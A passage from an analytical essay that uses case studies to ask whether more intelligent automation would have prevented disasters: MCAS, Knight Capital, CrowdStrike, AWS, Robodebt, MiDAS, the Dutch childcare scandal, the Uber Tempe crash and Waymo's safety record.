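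On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings, causing MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly when it should have done nothing. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people.

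The investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including poor maintenance. According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set the events in motion but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The software's part in the crash was a specification failure. MCAS worked as designed, but the design relied on a single sensor reading being correct.

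MCAS needed a way to detect that the nose was not too high. The second sensor and the plane's other instruments could have shown that something was wrong, and there were minutes to act. If anything, MCAS had too much authority, since it could keep pushing the nose down against the pilots' efforts. Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay off if their readings disagree. Boeing also limited how often and how strongly MCAS can push, so that the pilots can always overcome it.

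When two sensors disagree, a simple comparison cannot identify the faulty one, so it has to switch MCAS off. A more intelligent program might use the plane's speed and pitch to work out which sensor had failed, and keep using the other. This advantage is small for MCAS, because pilots can fly the plane without it. It would matter more in a system that cannot safely stop, like Ariane's guidance unit.

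In 2016, two years before the crash, a Boeing test pilot wrote in text messages that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator, The Phnom Penh Post reported. The warning did not lead to a safer design.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

On the morning of 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a large American broker, began to buy and sell shares that no customer had ordered. The firm could have stopped the trading at any time. Nicholas Carr used the episode to illustrate the mindlessness of computers. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the account by the US markets regulator, the SEC, shows that many people and systems had the information needed to prevent the accident.

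Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It was supposed to stop when the customer's order had been filled. Power Peg, an old part of the program, had once used its own counter to do this. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

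In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the same switch, a "yes" or "no" setting attached to each order. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, the seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch turned Power Peg back on. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of those positions.

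This was a coding fault that arose during installation, since the eighth server ran code that Knight had not meant to run. To stop, the server needed a signal that it had already filled the orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled, but nobody had connected it to the server.

Either a control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones or a limit on Knight's total position would have exposed the problem. One internal account, where the unwanted shares accumulated, had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to anything that could stop trading. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit of that size would probably have tripped almost at once. Knight would have needed a higher limit to avoid halting on busy days, but at that rate even a $200 million limit would have stopped the trading within a couple of minutes.

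From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". The messages were not designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A more intelligent program that could read them and work out what they implied might have raised the alarm an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. But as the SEC pointed out, a procedure that fed the messages into Knight's ordinary monitoring could also have prevented the losses.

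While the orders were still going out, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, but removing it brought Power Peg back on those servers as well, and the losses grew. An intelligent program might have made the same guess, which is a reason for caution about relying on intelligence in an emergency. Knight could have disconnected from the market first without diagnosing the problem, but it had no procedure that told its staff when to do so.

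The SEC announced in October 2013 that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### One fault on millions of machines

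Knight's mistake was confined to eight servers, but on 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers all over the world. Its product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike often sends out small files that describe new kinds of attack, so that it does not have to replace the program each time.

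According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company introduced a type of file in February with 21 fields, each to be compared with a piece of information from the computer, but the program supplied only 20 pieces. For months this did no harm, because the 21st field in every file contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing piece. When the July update put a specific value in that field, the program tried to read a 21st piece, went past the end of its list into memory it should not have accessed, and crashed Windows.

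CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops. Falcon loads early when a computer starts, so that malware cannot get in first. The number of Windows computers online with Falcon did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

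A bounds check would have prevented the crash without making the program any more intelligent. It compares the position a program is about to read with the length of the list, which in this case was 20 entries. Programmers have long used such checks to prevent this kind of error. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July, six days after the crash, and added a check on the number of fields to its build tools two days later.

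CrowdStrike had a program that checked each update before release. It passed the faulty file because it compared the file with the written definition, which specified 21 fields. The company's 12 automated test cases also missed the fault because they all had a wildcard in the last field.

The sixth and simplest fix on the company's list was to release each update in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those 8 million machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 80,000 of them and spared the rest. Staged release limits the damage even when nobody has foreseen the fault, but most customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, which is presumably why the company had valued speed.

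Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, rents computers and storage to other companies. Its outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 started with a fault much like CrowdStrike's, but the recovery was far more complicated. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a system that maintains the DNS records for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Computers use DNS records to look up the numerical address behind a name. One program wrote plans for the records. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that the work would continue if one copy failed.

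Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in use. That night one Enactor ran into unusually long delays after its check. Meanwhile a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow Enactor then applied its outdated plan over the new one. The second Enactor deleted that plan because it was so old, which removed every address for the database. This left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, and engineers had to repair them by hand.

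As at Knight, this was a coding fault, because the software did not do what it was supposed to do. The slow Enactor could have checked again whether its plan was out of date, and it had time to do so because it was already running late. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have prevented the outage, provided that no other Enactor could write between the check and the write. A rule against deleting the plan in use would also have prevented it.

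The addresses disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m. The disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. because other systems had fallen behind. The system that manages AWS's physical servers tried to renew its contact with all of them at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks started removing working equipment from service because new servers came into use before their network connections were ready. Engineers turned off that automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

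This second stage offers the best argument for a more capable system in any of the six accidents. The situation was new, the information was in AWS's monitoring systems, and there were hours to use it. People eventually worked out what to do, and a more capable system might have done so sooner. It might also have made things worse, as Knight's engineers did. Charles Perrow's theory fits this stage well, since the parts interacted in ways nobody had planned for.

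AWS's repairs were mostly simple. It switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to limit how much equipment the health checks could remove, slow incoming work when queues grew long, and test the recovery process that had failed. The total harm to customers is hard to measure. heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

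### Counts of causes

Four of the six accidents began with coding faults, and the other two, Ariane and MCAS, with specification failures. This split is probably unrepresentative. Leveson and Turner thought the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding faults, and that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or conditions nobody had planned for. They based this on their expert judgement rather than a count of accidents.

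In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often because the written requirements differed from what the system needed, or because people misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

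Lutz's findings are better evidence about ordinary faults than a list of disasters, because she did not choose her cases for their consequences. But they come from two space projects of the 1970s and 1980s, and from errors that testing caught before they could do harm. Errors that escape testing may be different. *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data* points out that detailed studies of this kind are rare, so it is hard to say how far her findings apply to trading systems or cloud computing.

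If Lutz's result holds more widely, intelligence could do more than the six accidents suggest. A machine can check whether a list has 20 entries without understanding anything. Understanding is more useful when people have left something out of the requirements, which is where Domingos and Pinker expect it to help. Even then, the machine has to be able to find out what is missing. However much general knowledge it had, Ariane's guidance unit could not have worked out the flight path of a rocket that had never flown, but it could have used the planned path if that had been in its memory.

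### What famous disasters leave out

A list of accidents does not give a failure rate. The Therac-25 at Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years before its first serious accident. Calculating how often Therac-25s overdosed patients would require the number of treatments on all 11 machines and the number of overdoses, including any that nobody recognised. Even the manufacturer was slow to connect the six known cases.

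The list also leaves out the harm that automation prevented. Falcon has blocked attacks that would have damaged some of the same computers it crashed. A company that removed its security software after July 2024 would have avoided one kind of outage but become more exposed to others. Radiotherapy machines save lives, and Leveson and Turner acknowledged that there is no simple way to decide when to ban a medical device that is also saving patients.

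Accident lists also leave out near misses. The blown fuses in Chicago prevented a deadly bug from doing harm, but they would have remained a minor annoyance if a physicist had not heard about Tyler and investigated. A list of accidents alone will contain many systems whose safeguards failed or did not exist and few whose safeguards worked, which makes safeguards look less reliable than they are. Such a list can also make safeguards look like a more complete solution than they are, because investigators who find a missing check naturally recommend adding it.

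### How the six accidents come out

A simple check could have stopped the fault that set off each of the six accidents. In every case something close to that check was already in place, which weakens the objection that the need for it is obvious only in hindsight.

| Accident | Simple check | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Compare the beam's settings with the turntable's position | Independent safety circuits on the Therac-20 |
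| Ariane 501 | Limit the size of the number, or stop the routine at lift-off | Protection for four similar variables |
| Knight Capital | Halt trading when the firm's total position passes a limit | A 2010 federal rule requiring such limits |
| 737 MAX | Leave MCAS off if the sensors disagree | A second sensor |
| CrowdStrike | Compare the number of fields with the number of inputs | A program that checked updates, but against the wrong number |
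| AWS | Check the plan's age again just before applying it | The same check, made too early |

A simple check would have been enough in six accidents, and none required a smarter machine. A smarter machine might have helped in two, at Knight before the market opened and at AWS during the recovery, by making sense of an unfamiliar situation from scattered evidence.

A capable AI might have helped more by reviewing the engineers' work than by running the machines. In CrowdStrike's code, it could have noticed that one file defined 21 inputs and another supplied only 20. It could have asked Ariane's engineers why they had protected only four of seven variables. The finished software would then have had fewer faults without being any more intelligent. This is a good reason to want more capable AI, but it does not show that the machine controlling the beam or the rocket should be more intelligent.

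Six accidents also do not show that simple checks are generally enough. To find out, researchers would need a complete record of failures and near misses from many systems, including how often people used each system, and would have to choose cases from it at random. Assessors could then apply the four questions to what the engineers knew at the time, before learning how the engineers fixed the fault.

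Replaying old accidents would test the machines more directly. The Ariane board did something similar when it ran the guidance software on a computer with data from the flight and reproduced the failure. Researchers could give a simple check and a more capable system the same records from the minutes before accidents, mixed with records from ordinary days, and count how many accidents each one catches and how often each one orders an unnecessary stop. False stops matter because a monitor that wrongly halted trading on 1% of days would shut a broker down two or three times a year, perhaps to prevent an accident that happens once in ten years. If the capable system caught more accidents than the simple check with no more false stops, that would be good evidence for putting more intelligence into the machine.

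## Automated decisions about benefits and fraud

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Unlike the software in most of these accidents, Robodebt's program largely did what its designers had planned, but the plan was wrong.

Australia pays income support to people who earn little or nothing, and the law bases each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office, however, held the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The welfare department had long compared those totals with the earnings people reported to it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an overview of the older practice by a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. Officers picked the files with the largest discrepancies, about 20,000 a year. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle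 the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

Robodebt removed most of that work. When the program found a discrepancy, the person had to explain it online. If they did not answer or could not explain it, the program spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income.

### Averaging a year's pay

Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the 13 fortnights from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, for a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, and truthfully reports zero income each time.

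The program divides A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year. Her 13 reports of zero were accurate and she owes nothing, but the reports now look false. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. (The real rules were more complicated.) On an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to only A$200, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, which brings hers to A$5,720.

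The result depends on the dates the employer gave. If the employer had reported that she worked from July to December, the same division would have given A$2,000 a fortnight for those months and zero afterwards, with no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Correct dates would not have helped someone who worked irregular shifts while claiming, because their pay varied within the period. A researcher who reported to the royal commission explained on Austaxpolicy that students were also at a disadvantage, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

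Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who earned A$2,000 in one fortnight and reported A$1,000 would pass the check if their average fortnightly income for the year was A$1,000.

The program was a specification failure when judged against the law. It was less clearly a failure when judged by what its makers wanted, because the officials in charge wanted savings and the program was a way to get them. Defining specification failure by what "the makers" wanted works best when the makers agree with each other and suffer the consequences of their mistakes, and neither was true here.

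### How silence became a debt

The averaging did so much damage because so few people could correct it. Only about 40% of the people contacted in the 2015 pilots responded. Letters about old debts went to addresses that people had left, or to online accounts they no longer checked. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. The department asked for details of earnings from up to five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some people confirmed online that the annual total was right, without any warning that the program would then average it.

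According to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The system also had coding faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing those faults would have left the averaging in place.

In September 2016 the department began to send 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. The number of cases rose roughly fiftyfold, and officers checked each one far less.

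According to Justice Beach's June 2026 Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that it had caused at least three known suicides.

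In 2020 the government announced that it would refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. An initial class action settlement added about A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known, and lawyers used them to reopen the case. Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation. Someone who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments are expected to go out between October 2026 and March 2027.

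SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The two settlements and the A$1.763 billion of unlawful claims add up to about that much, so most of the "cost" appears to be money that nobody owed. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

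### Michigan's fraud findings

The American state of Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance, but went further and concluded that people had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS identified fraud and set penalties in about 50,000 cases involving 40,000 people, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In many of these cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the rest could then appear to have hidden seven weeks of work.

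Robodebt inferred that people owed money. MiDAS also made findings of fraud, which are claims about what people intended. Even a perfect record of weekly wages can't show whether a person lied or misunderstood a form.

People also had trouble answering the accusation. Claimants who later sued in federal court said the system had sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and treated a missed deadline as grounds for a fraud finding. The state auditor found that the agency had failed to give adequate notice in 2014, so people could not appeal in time, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports.

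Three error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they describe different groups of cases:

- On appeal, only 8% of fraud findings survived. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this says little about the findings that nobody challenged.
- In 2016 the agency reviewed more than 20,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the result as 93% wrong.
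- By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement, and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%.

The error rate was half as high when staff were involved. Their involvement may have helped, but the cases were not assigned at random, and staff may have handled those with better evidence. Staff involvement did not remove the main fault either, and people add little protection when they follow the same bad rule as the computer. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in the third group, or about a third of all the cases reviewed in that group.

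The reviews showed that the agency had accused thousands of people of fraud without adequate evidence, but a reversal does not always mean that the claimant was innocent. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the use of averaged wages, the agency reversed cases that relied on them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were hard to persuade to provide one. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have been overpaid.

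Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan describes as designed to operate without human oversight. In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the system decide fraud cases alone. It announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The state also agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan. In 2022 it reached a $20 million settlement in a class action brought by the people it had wrongly accused.

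### The Dutch childcare scandal

Automation played a smaller part in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of families over childcare benefits. The authority paid parents in advance towards the cost of childcare and later checked some of the claims. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on earlier cases to score how likely each application was to contain a mistake, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found this use unlawful and discriminatory.

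The model helped decide whom officials would examine, but not what a family owed. Officials also suspected whole groups of parents because they had used the same childminding agency, and stopped their payments. The authority read the law so strictly that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare bill could lose the entire benefit. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not account for €300, the authority could demand all €10,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

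A more accurate model would have flagged fewer honest families for examination, and removing nationality as an input would have made it fairer, but neither change would have helped the parent with the missing €300. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed these families. The cabinet resigned a month later.

### People who saw the mistake

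The answers to the four questions about accidents are mixed for Robodebt. The program could not have worked out the warehouse worker's fortnightly pay, because many different patterns of work add up to A$26,000. But a program with some general knowledge could have recognised that the total did not prove a debt. A simple rule, such as "raise no debt without evidence of fortnightly pay", could also have prevented the error.

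*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists officials who objected to robodebt from the start. In November 2014 David Mason, a policy director in the department responsible for welfare law, called the proposal flawed because the law assessed income by the fortnight. In-house lawyers gave similar advice. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, another manager in that department, wrote that the plan was probably unlawful and would be inaccurate.

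The proposal that went to the cabinet two months later did not mention averaging and said that no change in the law was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the royal commission and cleared four. It found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The second official had raised concerns about the averaging in January 2015, so she understood the problem.

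Staff who handled the files also saw the problem. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later she wrote to the head of the department, whom she feared others were misleading about the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and the department never had the advice finalised.

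The scheme changed only after two people took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the government that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Soon afterwards the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. Mason had made much the same argument five years earlier, but the court could make the government act on it.

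A more intelligent program in Taylor's position would have faced the same problem she did. It might have flagged every doubtful file, but its managers could have turned the flags off or instructed it to treat averaging as lawful. If it had relied on the department's documents, it would have had the same misleading account as the cabinet. Recognizing a problem prevents harm only if whoever recognizes it can stop the process or reach someone who will. An unusually careful program might have left a written objection in hundreds of thousands of files, which would have been harder to explain away in court, but the department already had written objections from its own staff, a tribunal and outside lawyers.

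The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that agencies listen to frontline staff, publish the rules their programs follow and give people a clear way to challenge a decision. It also asked the government to consider a body that could monitor and audit automated decisions. Such a body would be useful, but it would be stronger if it could also halt a program. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and, after officials misled him, reported that it complied with the law. Ministers then cited his report against their critics.

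### Reading every file

There is also a good argument that more capable AI would have helped. The department replaced its officers with averaging because individual reviews were expensive. It had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from just three tax years, and at 20,000 files a year, its officers would have needed 43 years to review them. If a capable AI model could do an officer's work for a few dollars a file, the department would not have had to choose between speed and careful review.

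Such a model could read the warehouse worker's payslips or bank statements, see that her pay stopped in December, and close the case without contacting her. It could write to the employer for the dates. If it found a real debt, it could explain the calculation, which Robodebt's notices did not do. Pinker and Domingos should expect intelligence to make a system safer at this kind of job, since no short list of rules covers every pattern of casual work.

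The model would still need evidence, but some employers had closed, others would not help, and many people had thrown away their payslips. In those cases nobody can tell what the worker earned, and the law has to determine who bears the loss. A less careful model could produce a plausible estimate of her fortnightly earnings, which would be a more sophisticated version of averaging and harder for her to refute. There may also have been less overpaid money to find than the government hoped. The royal commission thought that officers' earlier reviews had probably already caught most of it, because they had started with the largest discrepancies.

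The commission also warned that more sophisticated AI could be worse than Robodebt. It cited the speed and scale of such systems and the difficulty of finding where they had gone wrong, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Because Robodebt applied a rigid rule, every averaged debt contained the same error, and one legal finding undermined hundreds of thousands of debts at once. A model that judged each file separately might make far fewer mistakes, but the mistakes would differ from file to file, and people might have to contest them one by one.

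The department could limit the damage by allowing the model to close a case or pass it to an officer, but never to raise a debt. A mistake by the model alone would then cost the government some money it was owed, but would not send a false demand to someone who could not pay. The officers would need enough time to review each case and disagree with the model, since people who check a usually reliable machine tend to stop looking closely.

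An agency could test the model against experienced officers by having both decide past cases that payslips later settled. It should count false debts separately from missed overpayments, and record how often each correctly answered that the evidence was insufficient. If the model wrongly found a debt in 1% of the 866,857 cases, about 8,700 people would face false debts.

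## Self-driving cars as a test of whether smarter is safer

Driving is a good place to look for the improvement that Domingos and Pinker expect from smarter machines, because it is easier to score than benefit decisions. The job changes little from year to year, cars cover enough miles to give steady crash rates, and people usually notice a crash. An agency that tests an AI model on old benefit cases can score only those where somebody kept the payslips.

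### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a safety operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. According to the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact.

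| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
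| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

She was walking across the road the whole time, and her successive positions would have shown it. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and based its path prediction on the new label. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

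The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that it had begun. By the time the pause ended, the crash was unavoidable, and the software was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a crash, not to make one less severe. The car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. It was traveling at 39 mph when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit the woman.

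The car had detected her early enough to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was still 243 feet away and needed only about 140 feet to stop, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. The crash was a specification failure, because the software followed a design that did not account for her.

The operator spent about a third of the drive looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The last time, she looked down six seconds before impact and didn't look up until one second before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Bainbridge expected that kind of uneventful record to dull an operator's attention.

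The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

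Even so, this is a rare comparison of sophisticated and simple automation in the same emergency, and the simple system probably would have done better. Volvo's braking system could not have driven the car across Tempe, but in this emergency it only needed to brake. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's system available and changed its own software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake hard to reduce an impact.

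### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
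|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The figures for serious injuries imply very few crashes, about 3 for Waymo where human drivers would have had 58. A standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the counts are about 182 and 1,023, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. These intervals allow for chance but not for mistakes in the benchmark.

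Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also adjust the count of human drivers' injury crashes upward, because police never hear about roughly 32% of them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

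The human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's crash rate does. Waymo has between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in every city, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The company's 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore reflect the human crash rates there more than the software's performance. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles, so an error in its benchmark would noticeably change the total.

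Waymo does the analysis, but outsiders can check it because the crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and Waymo published its method in a peer-reviewed journal. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

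Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The cars have also driven too few miles for deaths to be measured separately. And the "average human" in Waymo's comparison includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

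### One fault in every car

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting other road users' intentions. The new method interacted badly with an existing feature that stopped the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now register that it was in the bus's way and drive on, past the flashing lights and the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, reports the defect in all 3,067 vehicles that ran the software. NPR reported that Austin's school district documented 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road.

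Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and had updated every car by 17 November. Nobody could correct a bad habit in 3,067 human drivers that quickly. But a software update had also given the whole fleet the fault, and the repair may not have been enough. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents on record had happened after it. Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March.

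One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", which overruled the car's correct decision to stop, and the car drove on. Five other drivers also passed the bus.

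Remote help failed differently on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), so many requests arrived at once that answers were delayed, and cars sat in intersections with their hazard lights on. Suppose 500 cars each need one answer a day and each answer takes a minute. One assistant could handle requests spread evenly over a little more than eight hours, but if they all arrived within ten minutes, it would take 50 assistants to keep up.

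Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Crash statistics do not include delays like this. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for emergencies. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies after more gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July.

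Floods exposed a fault in Waymo's cars that resembles the one in Tempe, in that a car could detect a hazard and still fail to avoid it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road that detected water it might be unable to cross could slow down without stopping.

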